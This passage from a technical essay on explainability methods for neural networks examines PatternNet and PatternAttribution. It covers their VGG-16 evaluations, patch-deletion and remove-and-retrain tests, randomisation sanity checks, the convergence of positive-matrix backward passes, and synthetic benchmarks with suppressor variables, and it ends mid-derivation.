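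PatternNet and PatternAttribution can give the same input opposite signs. Suppose the signal lies along $(1, 0.5)$ and the distractor along $(1, 1)$, so the exact filter is $(2, -2)$. For $y = 0.5$, PatternNet returns the signal, $(0.5, 0.25)$. PatternAttribution multiplies each component of the signal by its weight and returns $(1, -0.5)$. The second input contains part of the signal, but that part lowers the output because the input's weight is negative.

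For one neuron, the scores add up to the output because $w^T a_+ = 1$, but this property, called completeness, may not hold across several layers. Suppose an output neuron adds two hidden neurons that behave alike and are uncorrelated, so its weights are $(1, 1)$ and its pattern is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the hidden values for an image are 4 and 0, PatternAttribution divides the output of 4 equally between the two hidden neurons. The second is off and passes nothing back, so only 2 of the 4 reach the pixels. The z-rule would have sent all 4 to the first neuron, because it multiplies by the actual values.

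Kindermans and colleagues state that the estimates also treat every neuron independently. A hidden neuron's signal is whatever varies with its output, but that output may be mostly distractor with respect to the class score. Splitting the two-number model into two layers shows the effect. One hidden neuron copies the first input, another copies the second, and the output neuron subtracts the second copy from the first. Large biases can keep both ReLUs on. The output neuron's pattern is $(1, 0)$, which correctly assigns everything to the first copy. But the hidden neuron that makes this copy has output $y + e$, and its pattern is $(1, 0.5)$ because the second input varies with $e$. PatternNet therefore returns $(0.5, 0.25)$ for $y = 0.5$, while the one-layer version of the same function gives the correct $(0.5, 0)$. PatternAttribution gives $(0.5, 0)$ in both cases, because the hidden neuron's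 zero weight on the second input removes the spurious entry.

### Measuring ρ in VGG-16

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. Kindermans and colleagues used a pretrained copy of the network and ImageNet photographs cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. They computed the patterns from the first half of the training images and fitted the readout vectors for $\rho$ on the second half. All the results come from the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used in either step.

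Computing the patterns took only three to four hours on four GPUs because they have closed formulas. Measuring $\rho$ took about 24 hours per estimator because every weight vector in the network needs its own regression. Once the patterns are computed, each map requires a single backward pass.

Random directions, used as a control, removed almost none of the correlation. The weights removed some in the first layer, where the filters resemble the patterns, but much less in the higher layers, and overall they did little better than random directions. Both learned estimators removed far more and performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers. In the dense layers, the two-component estimator was best, while the linear one left considerable correlation in the remainder.

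Kindermans and colleagues concluded that the weights of VGG-16 do not show what its neurons detect, and that the network operates largely in the regime where distractors determine the weights. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, because the filter-based estimator would have scored 1 if the neurons' inputs had contained only a signal and unstructured noise, and their weights had pointed along the signal.

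The second conclusion is less secure, because a filter can miss the signal even when there is no distractor. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both equal $y$ and the filter is $(1, 0)$. The filter-based estimate is $(y, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, y)$. A readout recovers $y$ perfectly from the remainder, so $\rho$ is 0. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often similar, so a low $\rho$ can result from this kind of duplication as well as from interference from a distractor.

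Comparing the weights with the learned patterns is also somewhat circular, since Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by maximising $\rho$. Testing on new images protects against overfitting but doesn't remove the patterns' advantage. If $y$ is the neuron's sum $w^T x$, as in the definition, both learned estimators have a $\rho$ of exactly 1 on the data used to fit them, whatever the network. According to the derivation, the two should therefore score the same in the dense layers. The linear estimator's lower score there must have another cause, perhaps differences between training and validation images, or a measurement of $y$ after the ReLU.

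### Deleting patches from 50,000 images

The second experiment tested whole attribution maps. Kindermans and colleagues divided each validation image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, added up the attribution within each patch, and sorted the patches from highest to lowest. In that order, they replaced up to 100 patches, or about 16% of the image, one at a time with their average colour and recorded the probability VGG-16 assigned to its original prediction. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly because the most important patches are replaced first.

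| Signal estimator | $\rho$ in VGG-16 | Place in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Two-component, as in PatternAttribution | High; best in the dense layers | 1st, by a large margin |
| Whole input (z-rule) | Not measured | 2nd |
| Filter ($w^2$-rule) | Some effect in the first layer, near random higher up | 3rd |
| Linear | High in convolutional layers, lower in dense ones | 4th |
| Random (random patch order in the deletion test) | Near zero | 5th |

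The linear estimator captured far more of the signal than the weights did, but, surprisingly, its maps were worse at finding the patches that VGG-16 relied on. The whole-input estimator came second, even though it does not separate signal from distractor. So a high $\rho$ for individual neurons does not guarantee a good map of the network, at least by this test.

The two-component estimator also came out best in the visual comparison, but the other three ranked differently than in the deletion test. On a photograph of a horn, the z-rule's heat map was noisy, the filter-based map showed some structure, and the linear estimator's map showed slightly more structure but was dense and had trouble with colour. The two-component estimator gave a crisp map. On six randomly chosen images, PatternNet's signal looked close to the original photograph, which Kindermans and colleagues counted in its favour.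 I find this weak evidence, because the whole-input estimator returns the original photograph exactly, and they note that this is uninformative about how the network operates. Whether a crisp map depends on the network's upper layers is a question for later tests.

### What deletion can show

Deletion measures how the output responds to a change, which is a property of the function. In a linear model, setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by exactly $w_i x_i$, so no map can beat gradient times input on this test. In the two-number example, the input $(-1.5, -2)$ gives an output of 0.5. Gradient times input produces the map $(-1.5, 2)$, which ranks the second number highest, and setting that number to its average of zero lowers the output to −1.5. PatternAttribution's map, $(0.5, 0)$, ranks the first number highest, and setting that number to zero raises the output to 2, so the test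 rates this map as worse even though it correctly shows the signal.

Summing scores over a patch can hide the difference between the methods. If both numbers belong to one patch, the distractor terms cancel and the patch total is 0.5 for the z-rule, the $w^2$-rule and PatternAttribution. Something similar may happen in VGG-16, whose first-layer filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels. Summing scores over 9 by 9 pixels would then remove much of the fine noise that the 2017 critique attributes to distractors.

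The linear argument therefore does not predict PatternAttribution's large lead on VGG-16. Its lead over the linear estimator must come from treating active and inactive inputs separately, since that is the only difference between the two.

As with any deletion test, the network may also lose confidence because it has never seen photographs with flat squares in them. Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with ROAR, or "remove and retrain". This procedure removes the highest-ranked inputs from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network has seen such images in training, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed inputs carried useful information. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and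 each level of removal, so the procedure requires a lot of computation.

They tested ROAR on artificial data whose informative features they knew. When the ranking placed those features last, accuracy stayed level until the other 75% of features had been removed. They also noted that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

ROAR comes closer than plain deletion to measuring what PatternAttribution is supposed to show. Suppose $y$ and $e$ both have variance 1 in the two-number example. A linear model retrained without the first input has a mean squared error of 1, which is no better than guessing the average. Retrained without the second input, it has an error of 0.5. ROAR therefore ranks the input that contains the signal higher, but it also gives the distractor-only input some importance because that input helps with prediction.

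Retraining lets the new network use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, as Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out. If a map always marks the outline of the object, the holes reveal its shape. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD, have a persistent bias connected with how blurry a map is. ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one whose decision is being explained. Kindermans and colleagues deleted patches without retraining, so their result is more informative about VGG-16 itself, but it is unclear how much of the fall in probability comes from the unnatural squares.

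### The average input in the two-component pattern

The linear estimator's poor $\rho$ in the dense layers cannot fully explain its weak results, because the weights did worse there and still produced better maps. The signs of the shares given to each input may be part of the reason. The filter-based rule gives each input a share of $w_i^2 / w^T w$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The pattern-based shares $w_i a_i$ can be positive or negative. In the example with filter $(2, -2)$ and pattern $(1, 0.5)$, they are 2 and −1, which sum to 1 but have absolute values that sum to 3. Errors in such shares could grow as they pass down through 16 layers.

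This applies to the two-component estimator as well, though, so it does not explain why that estimator came first. Rewriting the numerator of $a_+$ suggests a reason:

$$E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y] = \underbrace{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E_+[y]}_{\text{covariance among active inputs}} + \; E_+[x]\,\big(E_+[y] - E[y]\big).$$

The first term is the linear estimator's covariance, restricted to inputs that activate the neuron. The second term points in the direction of those inputs' average. Alone, it would give shares proportional to $w \odot E_+[x]$, which is the z-rule with the average active input in place of the actual input.

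PatternAttribution is therefore partly a covariance method and partly an averaged z-rule. Since the z-rule came second in the deletion test, the z-rule part may account for some of PatternAttribution's success. This is a conjecture, because Kindermans and colleagues did not run the deletion test with each part alone, which would settle the question.

### Does a constant shift change the pattern?

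PatternAttribution gave identical maps for the two MNIST networks. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues wrote that it is input invariant "by construction" because it relies on covariances. The argument is correct for the linear pattern $a$. Adding a constant vector $m$ to every input doesn't change $\mathrm{cov}[x, y]$, and the adjusted bias keeps $y$ the same, so $a$ doesn't change either.

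For the two-component pattern, the printed formula gives a different result. The following calculation is not in either 2017 paper. After the shift, the same inputs switch the neuron on, and the numerator becomes

$$E_+[(x + m)y] - E_+[x + m]\,E[y] = E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y] + m\,\big(E_+[y] - E[y]\big).$$

The additional term vanishes only if the neuron is active for every input. Otherwise, $E_+[y]$ is larger than $E[y]$, and the pattern generally turns towards or away from $m$. A covariance within the active group would subtract $E_+[y]$, and the shift would cancel. The printed formula subtracts the overall mean $E[y]$ instead, so the active part is not a covariance by itself, although the active and inactive parts add up to a covariance.

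The two-number example shows how large the effect can be. Let $y$ be uniform between −1 and 1, let $e$ have mean zero, and apply a ReLU after the filter $(1, -1)$. Among inputs that activate the ReLU, $y$ averages 1/2 and $y^2$ averages 1/3. Shifting both inputs by −1 requires no change to the bias, because the filter subtracts one input from the other.

| | Before the shift | After a shift of (−1, −1) |
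|---|---|---|
| Numerator of $a_+$ | (1/3, 0) | (−1/6, −1/2) |
| Pattern $a_+$ | (1, 0) | (−0.5, −1.5) |
| PatternAttribution for $y = 0.5$ | (0.5, 0) | (−0.25, 0.75) |
| The same, with $E_+[y]$ in place of $E[y]$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The input with the signal gets all the credit before the shift, but most of the credit goes to the input that contains only the distractor afterwards. A distractor with a nonzero average has the same effect as a shift. Kindermans and colleagues wrote that the two-component estimator reduces to the linear one when the relation between input and output is linear, but this holds only if the distractor averages zero among the active inputs.

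In a deep network, the shift damages only the first layer of patterns because it doesn't reach the later layers. It would still affect first-layer patterns on MNIST. A pixel that is black in every image has a pattern entry of exactly 0 when black is coded as 0. When black is coded as −1, the printed formula gives that pixel a nonzero entry for every first-layer neuron that is sometimes on and sometimes off.

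The heat maps may have been identical because Kindermans and colleagues computed the patterns once and used them for both networks. This would fit their remark that methods based on "network/pattern weights" are invariant when the two networks have identical weights. They may also have used a version of the formula with $E_+[y]$ or centred the data first, or the differences may have been too small to see. The calculation shows only that the printed formula does not guarantee identical maps when someone recomputes the patterns on shifted data, not that their maps are wrong.

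SignXAI, a software package for explanation methods, includes the pattern module of an earlier library, iNNvestigate, which follows the printed formula. For ReLU neurons, the module averages $x$ and $xy$ over the active inputs but $y$ over all inputs. It computes $y$ without the bias, so the shift also adds the constant $w^T m$ to $y$. This constant cancels, but the term $m(E_+[y] - E[y])$ remains, so recomputing the patterns with this code after a shift would generally give different ones. The module is written for Keras, whereas Kindermans and colleagues used Theano for their VGG-16 experiments, so it is not evidence of how they made the MNIST maps. According to a copy of iNNvestigate's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, PatternNet is not available in version 2.

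Two simple changes would restore the invariance. One is to subtract the average image first, as for the other methods. The other is to replace $E[y]$ with $E_+[y]$, which makes $a_+$ a true covariance formula for active inputs, as in the last row of the table. With the second change, however, the remainder can contain information about whether the neuron fired, which deriving the two patterns together was meant to prevent. Giving each case, firing and not firing, its own constant offset as well as its own pattern would avoid that problem.

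## Testing whether PatternAttribution depends on the whole network

PatternAttribution's heat maps of VGG-16 were crisp, and deleting the patches they ranked highest lowered the network's confidence fastest. Neither result shows that the maps depend on all 16 layers. The last layers separate the classes, so a map that doesn't depend on them cannot explain why the network classified an image as "cat" and not "dog". In 2018, researchers began to test for this dependence by destroying part of a network and checking whether the map changed.

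### Replacing trained weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the check. Julius Adebayo and Been Kim had also worked on *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. The check requires maps to change when the network loses what it has learned, whereas input invariance requires them to stay the same when the predictions do.

The parameter-randomisation test computes a map for a trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers, and computes the map again. It repeats this for each lower layer in turn until every layer is random. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

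They tested the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backprop's. The networks were Inception v3 for ImageNet and smaller ones for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured similarity by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by two image measures. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

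The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. On an X-ray from a bone-age dataset, Guided Backprop's maps from a trained and a random network were virtually indistinguishable. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the signs changed, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

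In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published with the paper, one referee asked for PatternNet to be included because it was designed to overcome known weaknesses of gradients. The final paper cites PatternNet but does not test any of the pattern methods.

### Why a long product of positive matrices approaches rank one

In *When Explanations Lie* (2019, published at ICML 2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested PatternNet and PatternAttribution along with other methods that modify the rules of backpropagation. They also reran Guided Backprop and confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the method's maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Guided Backprop still failed when only later layers were randomised.

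For most of these methods, the backward pass multiplies one matrix per layer, so the map is

$$M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n v,$$

where $M_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the image and $v$ selects the class. The gradient's matrices contain positive and negative weights. The $z^+$-rule, a variant of the z-rule, shares relevance only among inputs that contributed positively, so its matrices have no negative entries. Deep Taylor decomposition uses this rule for layers that follow a ReLU.

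Consider a network with two pixels, two neurons in each layer, and the matrices

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = M_3 = M_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of the product is the map for one neuron at the top.

| Product | Map for first neuron | Map for second neuron | First pixel's share in each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 80%, 67% |
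| $M_1 M_2$ | (10, 3) | (8, 3) | 77%, 73% |
| $M_1 M_2 M_3$ | (28, 9) | (26, 9) | 75.7%, 74.3% |
| $M_1 M_2 M_3 M_4$ | (82, 27) | (80, 27) | 75.2%, 74.8% |

With four layers, the maps for the two neurons are nearly the same apart from their size. If we replace $M_4$ with a different positive matrix, whose columns are $(1, 3)$ and $(5, 1)$, the maps become $(106, 36)$ and $(166, 54)$. The first pixel's share is 74.6% in the first map and 75.5% in the second, so the maps keep nearly the same shape even though the top layer has changed completely.

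This happens because each new column is a sum of the old columns with positive coefficients. For example, $(82, 27)$ is twice $(28, 9)$ plus $(26, 9)$. Such a sum lies between the columns it combines, so the angle between columns can shrink but never grow. In the limit, all columns point in one direction $c$ and the product has rank one:

$$C = c\,\gamma^T, \qquad Cv = (\gamma^T v)\, c.$$

Since $\gamma^T v$ is a single number, the upper layers can change only the size and sign of the map. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices converges in this way if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. In their simulations with matrices the size of VGG-16's, the columns were the same to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

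Negative entries can prevent this convergence. Changing one sign in $M_2$ gives a matrix with perpendicular columns, $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. This matrix only rotates and scales vectors, so a product of many copies still has perpendicular columns.

### Convergence in the pattern methods

The theorem does not cover PatternAttribution because the method's matrices contain products of weights and patterns, $w \odot a_+$, which can be negative. Sixt and colleagues relied mainly on measurements for PatternAttribution, though they had a theoretical argument for PatternNet.

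They argue that a pattern in PatternNet is the weight vector multiplied by the covariance matrix of the inputs, up to scale. Repeating this multiplication, a method called power iteration, finds the direction in which the data vary most, and even a single step pulls different vectors towards that direction. In the two-number example with $y$ and $e$ of variance 1, neurons that copy the first and second input have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are 90 degrees apart. Their patterns, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$, are only 18 degrees apart.

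In almost every layer of VGG-16, the pattern matrix stretched vectors more than six times as much along its strongest direction as along its second strongest. The derivation has a small flaw that does not affect the measurements. It uses $E_+[y]$ in the formula for $a_+$ where Kindermans and colleagues printed $E[y]$, so the algebra describes the version that is invariant to constant shifts.

Sixt and colleagues could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, but they found that the strongest direction was considerably more dominant in its matrices than in the plain weights. In some layers, this direction also lined up with the strongest direction of the next layer, which speeds up convergence. They acknowledge that this part of the argument relies on a single set of patterns. The negative entries may be too weak to stop the convergence, since each neuron's entries add up to 1 and so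 the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. In the simulations, chains of matrices still converged when the negative part was small enough.

To measure convergence directly, they replaced the relevance at a high layer with random vectors and passed these down through the trained network. At each lower layer, they computed the cosine of the angle between two of the results. A cosine of 1 means that the vector at the top has no influence on the direction of the map. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, using five random vectors for each of 200 images.

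| Method | Result of the convergence test |
|---|---|
| Plain z-rule (gradient times input) | No convergence |
| $z^+$-rule | Among the fastest; median cosine above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network |
| PatternNet | Among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Slower, but still exponential; cosine of at least 0.99 |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance kept apart | Among the fastest |

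A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the upper layers still have a little influence on PatternAttribution's maps, whereas they have practically none on the $z^+$-rule's maps. On one photograph, the $z^+$-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled to run from 0 to 1, had a difference with an L1 norm of only 0.000371.

Two further tests split the methods into the same two groups. The maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Randomising the weights from the top down also left the converging methods' maps nearly unchanged. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, PatternAttribution's map switched sign.

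DeepLIFT is the exception because of how it treats negative relevance. It propagates differences from a reference point and records positive and negative contributions separately, but negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive relevance in the layer below. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange between negative and positive relevance, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

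They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because nobody knows what the correct map looks like, and because each image in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet contains only one class of object. With only one class in the image, a map that would be the same for every class still looks right.

### Objections to the randomisation test

The main reply came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), so they were defending their own method. They started from a conflict between two tests on three ImageNet networks. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods under randomisation, but clearly better when the test replaced high-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured the fall in the class score.

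Noise is one cause, because SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about zero for unrelated noisy maps. A method that returned random pixels would therefore get an almost perfect score. Raw gradients resemble noise, which raises their scores regardless of how well they explain the network.

The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Let $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where only the upper part $g$ becomes random. If $\phi$ does not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map should give the lake a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in $\phi$ also tend to remain influential. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, then by a theorem in the paper, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the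 larger positive contribution is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomising one layer can leave even the outputs much the same.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but cannot rank the methods that pass. In the version published at the CVPR conference, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) also warn that tuning a method's settings to do well on the test may select for noisier maps.

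These objections weaken the comparison of SSIM scores in *When Explanations Lie*, since noise probably accounts for some of the gap between gradient methods and the rest. They do not affect the convergence measurements, which use neither SSIM nor random weights. Intact lower layers can explain why the maps of two classes are similar, but not why they are almost identical.

### Revisions of the test up to 2026

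Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), by Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld, used images with two objects and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This is consistent with the earlier failures, because the two trained networks can differ in every layer, so a method whose maps depend only on early layers could also pass.

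Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two revised tests from their workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before making the comparison, which removes some of noisy methods' advantage. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. Gradient methods did worse than before, while Guided Backprop and the $z^+$-rule scored about the same. The reduction is small, so this kind of noise explains only part of the gap.

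Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map's scores rises, instead of comparing maps. This relies on the assumption that a random network should produce a less orderly map. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best. Both tests are part of Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations.

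Papers from 2026 still use the original test, often with additional measurements. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a weather model and compares the maps from five random networks with each other and with the trained model's map. The random networks' maps were more similar to each other than to the trained model's, so the map depends on training. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the result can depend heavily on the measure. After full randomisation, one of its maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap between the two maps' top tenths was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

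*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a new case of the 2019 problem. Its SplitLRP method uses non-negative weight matrices, and randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left the ranking of SplitLRP's scores almost unchanged (rank correlation of about 1.00). The paper attributes this to gradients exploding as they pass through these matrices. The result would also follow from the rank-one theorem.

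### What failure means for a method that shows the signal

One could argue in defence of the pattern methods that the signal is partly a fact about the data. Randomising the last layer doesn't change where the cat is in a photograph. Sixt and colleagues themselves remark that convergence to a single direction might even be desirable for PatternNet, if that is the direction of the signal. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) makes a similar case for modified backpropagation in general, arguing that the maps represent the information in the input that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel.

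But a signal depends on the output it is defined for. In the two-number example with equal variances, the pattern is $(1, 0)$ for the output $x_1 - x_2$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ for the output $x_1 + x_2$. Likewise, if the signals for "cat" and "dog" differ, a signal map that is the same for both is wrong for at least one of them. The defence is even weaker for PatternAttribution, which is meant to show contributions to the class score, because those contributions depend on the weights of every layer.

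The randomisation test is also hard to apply fairly to these methods. Anyone who randomises the weights should also re-estimate the patterns, because the old ones were estimated for the original weights. Sixt and colleagues describe randomising the weights but don't mention re-estimating the patterns. PatternNet's backward pass contains no weights, so with the old patterns, randomisation can affect the map only by changing which ReLUs are on. In PatternAttribution, the products of the new weights and the old patterns no longer add up to 1. Their sum can even be negative, which may be why the map's sign flipped. The tests with random classes and random vectors are better evidence because they don't change the weights.

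On that evidence, PatternAttribution's maps of VGG-16 are a poor guide to why the network preferred one class to another, and to faults in its upper layers. The highlighted pixels may still be important, because early layers may have detected real features there, and deleting the edges of the only object in a photograph will lower the score of almost any class that fits it. PatternAttribution could therefore score best on the 2017 deletion test with maps that depend little on the upper layers. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be good enough for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive.

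Passing the test is little evidence that an explanation is good, because the raw gradient passes and still returns the filter $(1, -1)$ in the two-number example. One of the NIPS referees noted in 2018 that the test can identify bad explanations but cannot really identify good ones.

### Software and applications

*iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018) introduced the iNNvestigate library, which includes reference implementations of PatternNet and PatternAttribution. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) shows that both methods need little code once the patterns exist. It builds PatternNet on the library's general class for backward passes, loads ready-made patterns for VGG-16, and obtains PatternAttribution by changing the parameters used in the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues also used iNNvestigate for their tests.

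PatternNet is harder to run on current software because the library's second version does not include it, but this does not show how many people use it or why the developers left it out.

*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a case study in autism, examined both pattern methods, among others, in the field that the covariance formula came from.

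## Synthetic data with known signal and suppressor variables

Randomisation tests can show that a map depends on the whole network, but not that it marks the right features. Nobody knows which features those are in a photograph, but researchers who generate synthetic data choose which features contain the signal. They can also add suppressor variables, based on the distractor argument.

### From distractor to test

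A suppressor variable is a feature that is statistically independent of the target but still improves prediction, because it helps cancel noise in other features. The second input in the two-number example is a suppressor. In medicine, a blood marker might reveal a disease that is equally common in men and women, while the marker's normal level differs by sex. A model diagnoses more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for each sex, so it gives sex a weight. A doctor who sees sex highlighted in the model's explanation may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease.

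This suggests testing attribution methods by generating data in which some features are independent of the target, training a model that needs those features, and counting how often a method ranks them above features that contain the signal.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, ran this test on images of 8 by 8 pixels. They had posted a first version in 2021. Stefan Haufe, who led the work on the covariance formula for brain imaging, and Klaus-Robert Müller, a co-author of PatternNet, were on the team, so they were partly testing their own methods. Each image is a sum of three parts:

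$$x = \lambda_1 a\, y + \lambda_2 d\, \rho + \lambda_3 \eta.$$

The class label $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The signal pattern $a$ has one blob in the upper left corner and one of opposite sign in the lower left. The distractor pattern $d$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ is normally distributed. The upper right corner contains no signal, so it is useful only for removing the distractor from the upper left. The noise $\eta$ is correlated across all 64 pixels.

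After scaling the three parts to the same overall size, they gave the signal a share $\lambda_1$ of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08 and divided the rest equally between distractor and noise, so at the highest level the signal had 8% and the other two had 46% each. They generated 100 datasets for each level, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. The models were a logistic regression and a single-layer neural network, which should in theory learn the same linear function. Both were nearly perfect at the highest level, and validation accuracy was at chance when there was no signal.

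They scored each map by comparing its absolute values with the list of signal pixels, where $a$ is nonzero. Their main measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random signal pixel scores higher than a random pixel without signal. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The other measure is the proportion of signal pixels among all pixels above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of the signal-free pixels fall below it. They added this measure because a model may use only some of the signal pixels, so a map that leaves some out should score only slightly lower.

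### How the pattern methods scored

All methods performed at chance when there was no signal. With more signal, they separated clearly:

| Method | Global map with a strong signal | Ranking of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance pattern, PatternNet | Both signal blobs, nothing on the right | Nearly perfect |
| PatternAttribution, FIRM | Lower left blob, upper left much weaker | Nearly perfect |
| Correlation with the model's output | Lower left blob, upper left much weaker | Next best, more variable |
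| SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition, LRP | Also marks the upper right | Moderate |
| LIME | Also marks the upper right | AUROC levels off near 0.6 |
| Permutation importance | Upper right stronger than lower left | AUROC levels off near 0.6 |
| Anchors | A few pixels, some of them in the upper right | Poor |

FIRM measures how much the model's expected output varies with one feature. SHAP, which comes from game theory, averages a feature's effect on the output over different sets of known features. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and uses that model's weights as the explanation. Permutation importance shuffles one feature and measures how much accuracy drops. Anchors searches for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction stable.

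The raw gradient also marked the upper right corner. On single images, however, it came third, after PatternNet and PatternAttribution and ahead of LRP.

PatternAttribution's upper left blob is weak because of how the method computes scores. In the earlier three-pixel example, multiplying the filter $(1/3, -1/3, 2/3)$ by the pattern $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(1/3, 0, 2/3)$. The third pixel has no distractor, so the filter gives it more weight and it gets a higher score. PatternNet shows the signal itself, so it gives the first and third pixels the same score.

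The test favored the pattern methods because their covariance formula estimates $a$, which the benchmark uses to decide which pixels are correct. In a linear model, the formula must find the right pixels given enough data, so the near-perfect scores mainly confirm that 800 images are enough. They provide little evidence about the layer-by-layer estimates in a deep network. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image barely resembled that image and closely matched the average map. This is expected in a linear model, where both methods return a fixed map times the output.

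The other methods' poor results are more informative, because a linear model with 64 inputs is an easy case. But these results count as failures only if a correct map must leave out suppressors, which is disputed.

### A two-feature derivation

A benchmark score may depend on settings such as the number of samples that a method draws. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, avoided this by calculating the scores exactly for two features:

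$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The class $z$ is −1 or 1. The noise terms are normal with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. Up to scale, the best classifier is

$$f(x) = x_1 - k x_2, \qquad k = \frac{c\, s_1}{s_2},$$

so the suppressor $x_2$ has a nonzero weight whenever the noise terms are correlated.

SHAP is a good case to derive because its two common versions fail for different reasons. It uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output of the model when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The score of the suppressor is its average effect over the two orders in which the features can become known:

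$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big).$$

The marginal version fills in an unknown feature from its overall distribution, ignoring the known one. Both features average zero, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = x_1$ and $v(\{2\}) = -k x_2$. Both halves of the formula then give the same result, and

$$\phi_2 = -k x_2,$$

which is gradient times input.

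The conditional version fills in the unknown feature from its distribution given the known one. Since $x_2$ predicts the noise in $x_1$ with slope $k$, the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $k x_2$, and

$$v(\{2\}) = k x_2 - k x_2 = 0.$$

On its own, the suppressor says nothing about the class, and this half of the formula correctly gives it nothing. The other half compares the output before and after $x_2$ becomes known, when $x_1$ is already known:

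$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) = k\big(E[x_2 \mid x_1] - x_2\big).$$

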